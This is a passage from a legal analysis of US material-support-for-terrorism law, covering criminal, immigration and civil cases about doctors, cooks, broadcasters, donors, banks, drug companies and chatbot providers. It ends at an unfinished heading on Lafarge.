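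The statute exempts "medicine", and Sabir argued that an ordinary person could not tell that this left out a doctor's care. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, which tried him, thought that no court had previously dealt with the prosecution of a doctor on such facts. On appeal, in *United States v. Farhane*, the Second Circuit accepted that "medicine" can mean either a drug or the art of healing. But it reasoned that the statute concerns what people *provide*, and that providing medicine means supplying drugs, whereas doctors practise medicine. It also cited a 1996 congressional report that limited the exception to "the medicine itself" and excluded "the vast array of medical supplies". On this reading, § 2339B allows someone to send al-Qa'ida antibiotics, but not bandages or a surgeon.

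The judges stressed that prosecutors had not charged Sabir with treating hospital patients "who coincidentally happened to be al Qaeda members". He had offered to work for the organisation, outside his hospital duties and under its orders. The court was not deciding the case of a doctor who had only treated such hospital patients, so this was only a remark, but it suggests that a professional who serves anyone who comes in does not place himself at a group's disposal, even if one of his patients belongs to it.

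One judge, Raymond Dearie, thought that Sabir had not yet done enough to be guilty of an attempt, because promising help in the Bronx fell far short of treating a patient in Riyadh. The majority answered that Sabir had already supplied "personnel", namely himself. Even Dearie would have found him guilty of attempting to provide personnel if he had brought another doctor to the meeting to make the same promises, and the majority saw no reason to be more lenient with a man who recruits himself. Someone who agrees to be on call for a designated organisation can therefore commit the crime before he does any work for it.

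### A television channel

Javed Iqbal ran a satellite television company in New York. In 2005 and 2006, the company accepted a fee to carry Al Manar, the Beirut station of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and sold the channel to American customers. According to JTA's *Man sentenced for broadcasting Hezbollah TV in New York* (2009), his lawyer said that Iqbal did not support Hezbollah and offered many channels, some pornographic, simply to make money.

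Iqbal also argued that the First Amendment protected him. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Man pleads guilty in Hezbollah TV case*, a judge rejected this in 2007 because the charges concerned what he did rather than what the channel broadcast. Iqbal and his co-defendant, Saleh Elahwal, then pleaded guilty to providing material support. Elahwal admitted that he had provided satellite transmission for about a year, in exchange for thousands of dollars, knowing that Hezbollah ran the station and had engaged in terrorism, according to the Department of Justice's *Man Pleads Guilty to Providing Material Support to Hizballah TV Station* (2008). The Investigative Project on Terrorism's *US v. Iqbal, Javed* lists sentences of 69 months for Iqbal and 17 months for Elahwal.

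This case is closer to ordinary commerce than the other criminal cases described here. Neither man's guilty plea involved an oath or a training camp, and Hezbollah paid for the service. The argument from fungibility fits this case poorly, because if Hezbollah paid the normal price, the service saved it no money that it could spend on violence.

Transmitting Al Manar helped Hezbollah directly, because Hezbollah used the channel to raise money and recruit volunteers for attacks. A plumber who fixed the station's pipes at the usual rate would have done much less harm, but he too would have provided a service, because § 2339B does not distinguish services by how much harm they do. The charge also did not depend on the station's own sanctions listing. Elahwal's work began about six months before the Treasury listed Al Manar, but Hezbollah had been a designated organisation since 1997.

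### Driving and cooking for fighters

Salim Hamdan was bin Laden's driver in Afghanistan. In 2008 a military commission at Guantánamo Bay convicted him of material support under a war crimes law, not § 2339B. The federal appeals court in Washington overturned the conviction in 2012 because material support had not been a crime under the international law of war when Hamdan was driving. The judges did not suggest that driving was too ordinary to count. The definition used in § 2339B lists "transportation", so a driver prosecuted in a civilian court could not use Hamdan's argument.

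In *Al-Bihani v. Obama* (2010), the same appeals court had held that the United States could detain Ghaleb Al-Bihani, who cooked for a brigade of Arab fighters allied with the Taliban and carried a weapon that he said he never fired. An army that captures an enemy unit may hold its cooks as well as its riflemen, because detention is meant to keep them out of the fighting rather than to punish them. The ruling therefore has little bearing on a caterer who lives at home and sells meals to a designated organisation.

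### Food, shelter and housework

Immigration courts see many such helpers because people who flee armed groups have often worked for them first, sometimes against their will. The immigration bar also covers more groups than § 2339B, because two or more people who engage in terrorist activity can count as a terrorist organisation even if the government has not listed them.

In *Singh-Kaur v. Ashcroft* (2004), an Indian man challenged his deportation after helping militant Sikhs. The Third Circuit agreed that he had provided material support, though by its own later summary he had admitted only to giving them food and shelter. In *Sesay v. Attorney General of the United States*, the same court considered the case of Musa Sesay, whom rebels in Sierra Leone beat and forced at gunpoint to carry weapons, ammunition, food and water. The court recounts that an immigration judge counted all of this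 as material support and found it irrelevant that Sesay had acted involuntarily.

In *Matter of A-C-M-* (2018), the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges, held that a woman had given material support to guerrillas in El Salvador who forced her, under threat of death, to cook, clean and wash their clothes. The guerrillas had kidnapped her in 1990 and made her watch her husband dig his own grave before they killed him. The Board held that an act counts as material support if a reasonable person could foresee that it would tend to keep the group going or advance it, however slightly. The majority reasoned that someone else would have had to do the housework if she had not.

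That reasoning applies fungibility to labour instead of money. It is weak on these facts because the guerrillas did not pay for housework and would presumably have forced another captive to do it, so it is hard to see what the work saved them, even though they gained some clean clothes.

Linda Wendtland, the dissenting Board member, objected that "another person would have needed to do so" is true of almost anything. By the majority's logic, she wrote, a person would give material support by handing a glass of water to a thirsty member of a terrorist organisation, treating his flu, selling him groceries on the usual terms or, if married to him, doing his laundry. The majority did not deny this, but replied that the Department of Homeland Security can waive the bar for routine commercial or social dealings and some humanitarian help, and that nobody would need such waivers if the bar did not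 cover trivial help. This is a fair point about the statute, but it helps applicants little, because officials decide whether to grant a waiver and courts generally cannot review their decisions.

Another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, has since refused to follow the Board. In *Ozurumba v. Bondi* (2025), a Nigerian man took a job as a cook at a rural camp, then discovered that it belonged to an armed group called the Unknown Gunmen. Guards would not let him leave. He cooked three meals a day for 15 to 17 leaders for about six months, the last three without pay, before he escaped.

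Two of the three judges held that Izuchukwu Ozurumba's support was not "material". They read the word to mean substantial enough, on its own, to help a group carry out its *terrorist* activities. The law lists safe houses, funds, weapons and training as examples, all of which a group can use or readily divert for terrorism. Ozurumba had only cooked dinner with the group's own groceries. The majority also decided that, as a captive cook, he had not lent the group legitimacy. It contrasted him with a man in an earlier case who had copied and distributed flyers for two terrorist groups, which publicised the groups and freed some of their resources.

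Judge Julius Richardson, in dissent, put the total at about 8,000 meals and began with the saying that an army marches on its stomach. His better argument was that the statute separately bars people who support "the commission of a terrorist activity" and people who support "a terrorist organization", while the majority's test seemed to merge the two. He also thought *Humanitarian Law Project* had already rejected the majority's approach. He was probably right, since the Supreme Court required no link to a particular act of terrorism there. The majority's reading is much closer to Justice Breyer's dissent in that case.

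### Is any help too small to count?

Money is the easiest kind of help to classify. In *Rayamajhi v. Whitaker* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in California, held that the immigration bar has no exception for small sums. In an earlier case, the Board of Immigration Appeals found that 1,100 Singapore dollars, given over 11 months, was substantial enough. One reason for strictness is that small gifts add up. In the *Boim* litigation over donations to Hamas, an appeals court in Chicago warned in 2002 that donors could escape liability by pooling small amounts to pay for an attack.

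The argument about pooling works less well for cooking or cleaning, because a thousand washed shirts can't buy explosives the way a thousand ten-dollar gifts can. Judge Richardson would answer that enough of any kind of help becomes important, and an organisation's members do need to be fed. The courts have not agreed, and the Ninth Circuit (2021) noted that it had never decided whether cooking is material support at all, or whether a small amount would be.

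A criminal defendant would find it hard to use *Ozurumba*. The immigration law gives examples of "material support" without defining it, so the judges could ask what "material" means. The criminal law defines the whole phrase to include any service, so a service does not also have to be important to count. Prosecutors have also brought charges over modest amounts. *United States v. Yusuf*, an account by a defence fund, the Muslim Legal Fund of America, describes how the government charged a Somali refugee over payments totalling less than $2,000. She had sent the money to friends who had joined the Somali group al-Shabaab, to settle a dead friend's debts.

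Courts are therefore unlikely to read a minimum amount of support into § 2339B. The main protection for someone who gives a designated organisation very little help is that prosecutors may not think the case worth bringing.

The law of treason was more lenient. In June 1942, German submarines landed eight saboteurs on the American coast. One of them met an old friend, Anthony Cramer, in New York, where they drank and talked in public places. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court overturned Cramer's treason conviction because the witnesses to these meetings had not seen him do anything that helped the enemy. Hans Haupt, the father of another saboteur, lost his appeal two years later. He had given his son a bed and helped him buy a car and get a job in a factory that made parts for bombsights. Most parents would give a son this kind of help, but it was also useful to a saboteur.

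Treason requires an intention to betray the country, and the trial judge told the jury to acquit Haupt if he meant only to help his son as an individual. Section 2339B requires no such intention. It also doesn't require proof that the act really helped the enemy, which prosecutors failed to provide in Cramer's case. If someone in Cramer's position today bought drinks for the leaders of a designated organisation at their request, he might have to rely mainly on prosecutors choosing not to charge him.

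### The motorcycle, the flour and the letter

None of these cases involved a mechanic, but some are close comparisons. A mechanic whose garage is open to everyone resembles the hospital doctor whom the judges in *Farhane* distinguished from Sabir. If he promises the group that he will keep its motorcycles running, he resembles Sabir, and he may be guilty before he repairs anything. Charging full price would not protect him, since Hezbollah paid for its satellite service.

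Talking the owner through the repair over the phone is closer to Warsame's English lessons. Judge Tunheim would have asked what the motorcycle was for, and might have let the mechanic go if the owner used it only for errands. But since 2010, a peaceful purpose has been a weak defence to a charge of training. The mechanic would do better to argue that he passed on only general knowledge.

The flour request is the most dangerous of the three if it comes from the group's welfare office, because planning a convoy for that office at its request is a service. Even the reasoning of the judges who sided with Ozurumba might not help the planner. They stressed that Ozurumba had cooked food the group already owned and had given it nothing it could divert, but a group can sell twenty tonnes of flour or feed it to its fighters. If the request comes from a relief agency, the planner is working for the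 agency, and prosecutors would have to show that he was also knowingly providing support to the group.

*Mehanna* leaves the Supreme Court's rule roughly unchanged for the group's letter proposing peace talks. Someone who translates that letter at the group's request has probably provided a service, even if the request came through an intermediary. The letter about the boiler is harder to classify because its author is asking for himself, and the cases on translation and teaching do not establish when help to one member becomes help to the organisation.

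## Does helping one member count, and what must the helper know?

The criminal statute, § 2339B, forbids support only "to a foreign terrorist organization". The immigration bar, as quoted in the Second Circuit's *American Academy v. Napolitano* (2009), covers support to a listed group or "to any member of such an organization". It also covers support to anyone who the helper knows, or reasonably should know, has committed or plans to commit terrorist activity. A refugee who translates a member's letter to his landlord about a broken boiler could therefore lose her asylum claim. In a criminal trial, she could argue that Congress knew how to mention members and left them out of the offence.

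Another part of § 2339B supports that argument. The reporting rule for banks covers money in which a designated organisation "or its agent" has an interest (U.S. Code, 2021), but the paragraph before it, which sets out the offence, does not mention agents.

A prosecutor would reply that an organisation can receive things only through people. Anyone who gives Hezbollah a truck, for example, has to hand it over to a person. So the missing words cannot mean that help is lawful whenever a member receives it. But they do suggest that the recipient's membership is not enough by itself, and that prosecutors must show that the help was for the group.

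### Money for al-Shabaab

The closest criminal case is the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Dhirane* (2018). Muna Osman Jama and Hinda Osman Dhirane raised money for al-Shabaab in online chat rooms. They invited committed supporters into a private "Group of Fifteen", whose members pledged regular payments of $50 to $200. Most of the money went to two women. One ran two safehouses in Nairobi for al-Shabaab, and the other bought vehicles and supplies for its fighters in northern Somalia.

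Jama and Dhirane said that these women were independent of al-Shabaab, so no money had gone to the organisation. Judge Anthony Trenga, who tried the case without a jury, found "surprisingly little case law" on who counts as part of a designated organisation and wrote his own test. A person was part of the group if she engaged in "significant activity" on its behalf, which he judged by seven factors, including how far the group directed her, whether she did similar work for the public, and whether she had access to its leaders. He found that both recipients met the test and sentenced Jama to 12 years and Dhirane to 11.

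Helton (2018), in *Construction Of A Terrorist Under The Material Support Statute*, objected that the test was vague and gave judges too much discretion. She worried that aid workers could not tell whether feeding one starving man, or taking tsunami relief to the brother of a Tamil Tiger, counted as support for a terrorist group. The problem had already come up in Somalia in 2009, when the US government's aid agency offered to pay charities to drill wells but proposed that they watch for al-Shabaab members drinking from them and report back. The charities had no way to do this, so they could not go ahead. Helton would have counted help as support only if the recipient was directly furthering the group's goals when he received it, so helping a fighter at home with a broken heater would probably not count.

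The Fourth Circuit upheld the convictions but adopted neither test. It said that Trenga's seven factors were unnecessary because the recipients did not have to be part of al-Shabaab. It was enough that Jama and Dhirane had collected money to meet needs that al-Shabaab had expressed, and had sent it to people associated with the group "for the sole purpose of funding al-Shabaab's activities". The court also found it irrelevant that some of the money might have paid for medical supplies, because the exception for medicine does not cover money.

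Under *Dhirane*, a donor can no longer escape liability by sending money through a sympathiser who never joined the group. The judges did not decide the opposite case, in which a member keeps the help for himself. But they looked at whom the support was meant for, not at whether the person who received it was a member, so a member can presumably receive help that does not count as support for the group.

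### A heater and a truck

Suppose a mechanic knows that his neighbour belongs to a designated organisation, and he repairs the neighbour's broken heater at the usual price. The neighbour asked on his own behalf, paid with his own money and will use the heater himself. On this reading of *Dhirane*, the mechanic has provided a service to the neighbour but not to the organisation. If the neighbour instead brings in a truck that the group has assigned to him, the mechanic is working on the group's equipment at the request of someone acting for the group. He has probably broken the law if he knows whose truck it is, even if it only carries vegetables.

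The type of object matters less than whom it serves. A heater in one of the Nairobi safehouses falls in the same category as the truck. The neighbour's own car is harder to classify if he uses it both to drive his children to school and to carry messages for the group. A jury would have to infer whom the repair was for from facts such as who asked for it and who would otherwise have paid. Trenga's factors could still be useful as evidence, although they aren't requirements.

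A prosecutor could use fungibility to argue that repairing the heater helped the group. If the organisation pays its members' household bills, a cheap repair saves it money. This may well be true of some groups, but the argument is too broad. Selling a member groceries would also count, and the word "organization" in § 2339B would then cover nearly everything that immigration law covers by adding "any member". The Supreme Court used fungibility to explain why Congress could ban peaceful support for an organisation, not to decide who had received the support.

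*Dhirane* offers the mechanic only limited reassurance, however. The court upheld two convictions, and any conclusion about helping with a member's private needs is only an inference from its reasoning.

### Working under the group's direction

A helper may also break the law by becoming the group's "personnel", which under § 2339B(h) means working under its direction or control, or helping to run it.

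The Second Circuit's *United States v. Ullah* (2026) is the most detailed recent reading of this rule. Akayed Ullah, who set off a bomb in the New York subway, had watched an Islamic State video that urged supporters to attack America. Prosecutors argued that he had supplied the group with personnel (himself) and a service (the bombing). Two of the three judges rejected both theories but left his life sentence for the attack in place. They reasoned that a person cannot work under the direction of a group that does not know he exists and could do nothing if he ignored it, even if he thinks of himself as its soldier. They found that the bombing was not a service to the group for essentially the same reason.

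The third judge, Steven Menashi, thought that the video gave a direction and that Ullah had followed it. The federal appeals court in Chicago had taken a similar view of Thomas Osadzinski, a student who wrote a computer script to copy and repost Islamic State propaganda after a video told supporters to spread it. Beck and colleagues argue that *Ullah* effectively requires direct communication with the group, and that prosecutors could not have charged Osadzinski under that ruling. They may be overstating it. The majority held only that the messages Ullah saw were too open-ended to put him under anyone's direction. It said it was not excluding directions that a group gives over YouTube, so a video with more specific orders might still be enough.

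Robert Chesney, a law professor, argues in *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder* (2010) that § 2339B's ban on providing personnel is, in a sense, a ban on membership, because a person who joins a group and accepts its direction has supplied it with personnel. The Supreme Court has said that the statute does not punish membership. Chesney thinks the Court's Cold War decision in *Scales* would seem to require proof of a guilty intention in such cases. The justices did not discuss the point in *Humanitarian Law Project* because the plaintiffs did not plan to join anything.

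An AI model is presumably not personnel, because the definition refers to "individuals". Its answers could still be a service that the company behind it provides.

### What the helper has to know

Section 2339B requires a helper to know about a group's designation or its terrorism, and also to know that he is supporting that group.

A mechanic may therefore know about Hezbollah's bombings and still be innocent if he thinks the truck in his garage belongs to a bakery. If he knows the truck is Hezbollah's, he can be guilty even if he has never heard of the State Department's list. His own attitude to violence does not matter. The trial court in *United States v. Al-Arian* required specific intent, but other courts rejected its approach, according to Said, who represented one of the defendants. The lower standard makes prosecutors' work easier because, as Chesney points out, they can charge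 someone they believe is dangerous without linking him to a particular plot.

A careless refugee could lose asylum without having committed a crime, because the immigration bar also covers helpers who merely should have known.

Liability under § 2339A depends on how the help will be used, so it does not matter whether the help goes to a member or to his organisation. Mending the neighbour's heater is a crime under that section if the mechanic knows the neighbour needs a warm room to build a bomb for an attack on a bus station. Beck and colleagues expect prosecutors to use this section more often after *Ullah*, but they warn that the knowledge it requires is harder to prove.

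Courts also treat some deliberate ignorance, known as wilful blindness, as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The person must believe that a fact is highly likely to be true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. The defendant had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

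A mechanic would be wilfully blind if he were almost sure that a fleet of trucks belonged to a cartel and told his clerk to stop the drivers from saying so. Never asking customers what groups they belong to is not wilful blindness on its own.

### Does a company know what a user tells its chatbot?

Now suppose the neighbour asks a chatbot about his heater and mentions that he belongs to a designated organisation. The model takes this into account in its reply, the company's servers store the conversation, and no employee reads it.

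The best argument that the company knows what a customer tells its chatbot is that the company chose to replace a clerk with software. When a customer tells a clerk something relevant to the clerk's work, the law generally treats the employer as knowing it too. If telling a chatbot didn't count, a company could avoid inconvenient knowledge by automating its front desk. Prosecutors could also cite *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which the First Circuit let a jury add together what different employees knew and treat the bank as knowing all of it, even if no single employee did.

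But the First Circuit was adding up the knowledge of people. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law on acting through others, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A company may be liable for what its program does, but the program is not an agent whose knowledge the law can attribute to the company. On this view, the company knows no more about the message than about an unopened letter in its post room. Even adding up what employees know is controversial. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the government prove guilty knowledge that way in a civil fraud case.

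In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when software acts. Computer programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and one side could cancel the trades only if the other had known of its mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, because his program did only what he had designed it to do. This approach would favour a chatbot's provider, whose engineers have never heard of the man with the heater. But *Quoine* was a contract case and does not bind American criminal courts. It also involved programs that followed fixed rules, whereas nobody at an AI company works out in advance what its model will tell a particular user.

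The American convictions described so far do not settle the matter, because in each of them a person knew, or believed he knew, whom he was helping. Section 2339B does not mention automated systems either. The argument that a company lacks knowledge seems stronger, at least when nobody has read the message. Wilful blindness requires an actual belief and a deliberate choice to avoid the truth, and it would be odd if a company with neither were easier to convict than one with both.

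The company's position changes once an employee reads the message, for example when a safety filter flags the conversation and a reviewer opens it. She may reasonably doubt what she reads, since people lie to chatbots, joke with them and use them to write fiction. A claim of membership is evidence, and how convincing it is depends on what else the user has said. If she believes it, the company probably knows from then on, because she learned it while doing her job. If she then set out to help a terrorist group, she could be guilty of an attempt even if the user had lied about being a member. Rafiq Sabir, the doctor who offered to treat al-Qa'ida's wounded, made his promises to an FBI agent, and the courts still upheld his conviction.

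Wilful blindness matters most after an account has been flagged but before anyone has read its conversations. A company that leaves conversations unread to protect its users' privacy, or because there are millions of conversations, has formed no belief about any particular user. Prosecutors would have a much better case if managers had learned that certain accounts almost certainly belonged to Hezbollah officials, then told reviewers not to open them. Knowing only that some users must belong to designated organisations is less damaging, because managers still would not know which answers were going to those users.

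A company that helps a user it knows to be a member has not necessarily supported his organisation. A man who says that he is a member and that his heater is broken is asking for help with his own home. If he says instead that he looks after the group's trucks and that six of them will not start, he has revealed that the repair is for the group. An employee who reads that message and lets the model go on answering is in much the same position as the mechanic who knowingly repairs the group's truck.

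## When is a company liable for ordinary services that terrorists use?

The Anti-Terrorism Act lets victims and their families seek damages from companies for helping terrorists. They have sued banks, drug makers, social media companies and a cryptocurrency exchange. These civil cases involve ordinary commercial services far more often than criminal prosecutions do.

Victims who sue need only show that their claims are more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than prosecutors must meet. But they must connect the company to an attack, whereas § 2339B requires only a connection to the group. A garage that repairs a designated organisation's trucks may therefore commit a crime without owing damages to the people the group later injures.

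### Who may sue

The Act, which AstraZeneca's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reproduces, lets any US national injured "by reason of an act of international terrorism" sue. Heirs can sue too, and a successful plaintiff receives three times the loss plus legal costs. International terrorism means violent or life-threatening crimes that appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government, and happen mainly abroad or cross national borders. If a cartel's bomb wounds a Mexican shopkeeper and an American tourist, only the tourist can sue under the Act, and only if the cartel appears to have intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government.

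For years the Act did not address people who merely help terrorists. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, addressed this gap in *Boim v. Holy Land Foundation* (2008). Hamas gunmen had killed an American teenager in the West Bank, and his parents sued several American donors to Hamas. According to the legal journal JUSTICE, the court held that the Act's silence about secondary liability (liability for someone else's wrong) "means there is none".

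The court still held that donors could be liable. It reasoned that giving money to Hamas is itself an act dangerous to human life, like giving a loaded gun to a child. A donor who knew about Hamas's violence could be liable even if he meant the money for a clinic, and the parents did not have to trace his money to the gunmen. This brought civil liability close to criminal liability under § 2339B. But Judge Richard Posner added that the Red Cross would not be liable for treating wounded terrorists, because it would be helping individual patients and not the group.

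In 2016 Congress filled the gap with the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act. Section 4 of the Act (*Public Law 114–222*) extends liability to "any person who aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". A designated foreign terrorist organisation must have committed, planned or authorised the attack. Victims of a group that is only on the Treasury's sanctions list therefore cannot use this provision unless a designated organisation also played one of those roles.

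Congress told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived with Bernard Welch, a burglar, and kept his books. He went out alone at night and came home with jewellery and antiques, which she helped him turn into apparently legitimate wealth. When Welch killed a homeowner during a break-in, a court held Hamilton liable for the death. She knew enough to realise that she was helping with some kind of property crime, and violence was a foreseeable risk, even though she did not know that he was going to burgle that house.

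### Why Twitter was not liable

In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul for ISIS. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, had done too little to remove ISIS videos, and had recommended those videos through their algorithms.

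The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Judge Pillard (2026), in *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*, a later appeal about drug companies, breaks the test into two parts:

- **Nexus** is how closely the help is connected to the attack that injured the plaintiff.
- **Culpability** depends on how much the defendant knew or intended, and on how substantial its help was.

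A plaintiff needs less evidence that a company meant to help when its service is more directly linked to the attack. If a shop rents a van to a man who has just described the bombing he needs it for, the link is direct, and a court can readily infer guilt from that single rental. If the shop rents vans to a group that also carries out bombings, the plaintiff needs much stronger evidence that the shop meant to help. Similarly, a plaintiff with weaker evidence of what a company knew must show that it gave more substantial help.

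The family's case was weak on both parts. The family did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on the platforms or that the gunman had ever used them. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and their algorithms matched its videos to interested viewers as they would cooking videos. The family mainly complained that the companies had failed to remove ISIS, but the law rarely treats a failure to act as aiding and abetting. The Court reasoned that if this failure were enough, the companies would be liable for every ISIS attack anywhere in the world.

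The Court might have ruled differently on other facts. A company may be liable if it provides a routine service "in an unusual way", such as by giving a terrorist group special treatment. It may also be liable if its help is so "pervasive and systemic" that it is practically a partner in everything the group does. The Court also left open the possibility that some companies have a legal duty to cut off dangerous customers, though the family had not identified such a duty for social media platforms. The family's claim that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS failed because the complaint gave too little detail about how much money was involved.

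Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but called the decision "narrow in important respects", as the law firm Akerman noted. An article in Lawfare argued that the Court had effectively rewritten the 2016 Act by loosening the framework Congress had chosen. This criticism has some force, since Congress said it wanted to give victims "the broadest possible basis" for relief. But Congress also required the help to be knowing and substantial, and to aid an act of terrorism. Without some such limit, a telephone company could owe damages for every attack by any group it knew was using its network.

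### Sugar, morphine and answering services

The Court was applying an old idea about sellers who know that a buyer is breaking the law. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), it cleared people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers, because the sales alone did not make them part of the distillers' conspiracy, even if they knew how the sugar was used.

In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), by contrast, the Court upheld a drug wholesaler's conviction. The wholesaler had mailed a doctor far more morphine than a normal practice could need and had offered him discounts on his biggest orders. The authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. It also mattered that the law restricted morphine, while anyone could buy sugar.

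In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the defendant ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. A California court held that this knowledge did not make him a conspirator. The court would have ruled differently if he had a stake in their business, for instance by charging them inflated prices, if his service had no lawful use, or if prostitutes made up an unusually large share of his customers. The court also said that when a crime is serious enough, a jury may infer from a seller's knowledge alone that he intended to help.

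This last point could count against a company that serves terrorists, since few crimes are more serious than a bombing. But Lauria knew how his customers were using his service, while a company may know only that a customer belongs to a violent group, not that he will use its service for violence. Section 2339B makes that difference irrelevant for designated organisations. A man who sold sugar to a group of distillers might go free under *Falcone*, but he could go to prison for selling it to Hezbollah.

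The Supreme Court applied the older cases again in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers for aiding illegal sales to its drug cartels. All nine justices ruled for the manufacturers (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*). Justice Elena Kagan accepted that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But she wrote that a manufacturer "is not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it does not stop from breaking the law (Reason, *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

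Mexico sued under a gun law rather than the Anti-Terrorism Act, but aiding and abetting means the same thing under both. Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit* describes a separate opinion in which Justice Jackson stressed that Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law. The manufacturers knew about a general problem, just as an AI company may know that some of its users must be terrorists. The ruling would protect a company less if it knew exactly which account belonged to which group.

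### Fertiliser, medicine and cryptocurrency

Appeals courts have since had to decide whether a company is liable when it knows much more than Twitter did. In the Second Circuit's *Ashley v. Deutsche Bank Aktiengesellschaft* (2025), Americans injured in Afghanistan sued several banks, including Standard Chartered, which had served two Pakistani makers of calcium ammonium nitrate fertiliser. Farmers bought nearly all of the fertiliser. But according to the complaint, about 1% reached insurgents, who used it in some 80% of their homemade bombs, and these bombs caused around 90% of American casualties in Afghanistan.

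In January 2013 an American general met senior executives of the bank in New York and gave them similar figures. He said the fertiliser companies had refused to help stop the smuggling, and he urged the bank to drop them. The complaint alleges that the bank continued to serve the companies.

The appeals court in New York agreed that after this meeting the bank was generally aware of its role, but still dismissed the claim. The bank had provided ordinary services to lawful businesses, and nothing suggested that it wanted the bombings to succeed or had helped the smugglers. The court thought the plaintiffs had focused on the value of the bank's services, when they needed to show that the bank had associated itself with the attacks.

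This result is striking because few companies will receive a clearer warning. But it depends on the intermediaries between the bank and the bombers. The bank's customers were manufacturers, and the bombers were at least one or two steps further away. The court did not decide whether the bank would have been liable if it had lent money directly to al-Qa'ida.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached a different result in *Atchley*. Hundreds of American soldiers, civilians and relatives sued 21 pharmaceutical and medical-device companies over attacks in Iraq by the militia Jaysh al-Mahdi. The militia was not a designated terrorist organisation, so the plaintiffs alleged that Hezbollah, which was designated, had planned and authorised the attacks.

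The plaintiffs claim that the militia controlled Iraq's Ministry of Health, used public hospitals as bases and moved death squads around Baghdad in ambulances. They say the companies tried to win contracts by paying officials bribes worth at least 20% of each contract and adding free drugs that did not appear in the ministry's records. One alleged payment was a batch of a haemophilia drug worth $3.7 million. The militia sold such drugs or used them to pay its men, and some American officials nicknamed it "The Pill Army".

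Pillard allowed the claim to go ahead. The companies had allegedly provided a routine service, selling medicine to a health ministry, in an unusual way, by bribing a militia. It was enough that the payments and the attacks happened in the same place and during the same years; the plaintiffs did not need to trace each bribe to a particular bomb. The companies could be liable without wanting the attacks to succeed, as long as they knew that the militia would use their help to commit more of them. Knowing only that their help was going to a terrorist organisation would not have been enough.

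None of this has been proved at trial. AstraZeneca and the other companies argue that the US government supported the ministry and encouraged them to supply it. They also say that free goods and commissions were standard in the ministry's large contracts, and that nobody claims they meant to help the militia.

The two appeals courts disagree about how much it matters that money is fungible. Pillard quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Humanitarian Law Project* that "[m]oney is fungible", and concluded that victims cannot be expected to trace a particular dollar to a particular attack. The companies' petition quotes *Ashley* as rejecting the theory that giving money to a group is enough to connect that money to its attacks. Each court has a point. Tracing cash is usually impossible, so a rule that required it would protect almost anyone who funds terrorists. But the civil statute covers help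 for an attack, and fungibility shows only that money helps a group in general.

The companies call this a square split between the courts. Fisch, Junck and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, think the facts explain most of the difference, as they write in their survey *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act*. The lawyers are probably right about the outcomes, since a bribe to a militia is much worse than a letter of credit for a fertiliser factory. The courts' disagreement about intention looks more serious.

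It affected *Troell v. Binance*, which a federal trial judge in New York dismissed in March 2026. The plaintiffs alleged that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had let millions of people open accounts without identity checks, helped users avoid sanctions, and warned the holders of terrorist-linked accounts after its software flagged those accounts. They pointed to $121 million in transfers through wallets allegedly linked to ISIS, Hamas and other groups. Binance had already pleaded guilty to breaking banking laws.

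The judge followed *Ashley* and required an intention to encourage or aid terrorist attacks, according to Freshfields' *Another Court Rejects ATA Claims After the Second Circuit's Decision* (2026). The judge reasoned that Binance's lax controls were open to everyone and that it had an arm's-length relationship with users who had terrorist links. This is a very broad view of a generic service, because a warning to a flagged account holder is a favour to that particular customer and looks more like the conduct in *Direct Sales* than like Twitter's failure to remove videos. The judge's stronger point was that nothing connected these transactions to the attacks that injured the plaintiffs.

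Fisch and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the plaintiffs could still amend their complaint after the dismissal. Another New York judge let a similar suit go ahead before *Ashley* was decided, but has since allowed Binance to ask again for dismissal. A judge in Alabama threw out a third suit because the complaint was badly drafted, and those plaintiffs have filed a new version.

The Supreme Court may soon settle the disagreement. In August 2026, the drug companies asked it to hear their case. On 9 November, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) invited the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, to give the government's view. Claims Journal's *Terror Suit Against Drugmakers Draws US Supreme Court Inquiry* (2026) describes this as a request for the Trump administration's input. In 2024, the previous administration criticised the appeals court's first ruling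 for the plaintiffs because the court had not traced a "definable nexus" between the companies' payments and the attacks.

This question matters especially to businesses in places that armed groups control. American victims have sued Bashar Masri, a Palestinian-American businessman, alleging that he supported Hamas through development projects in Gaza. He denies it. The Jerusalem Post's *US Court denies request to pause discovery* reports that the court has refused to pause the exchange of evidence.

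### What happened to Lafarge

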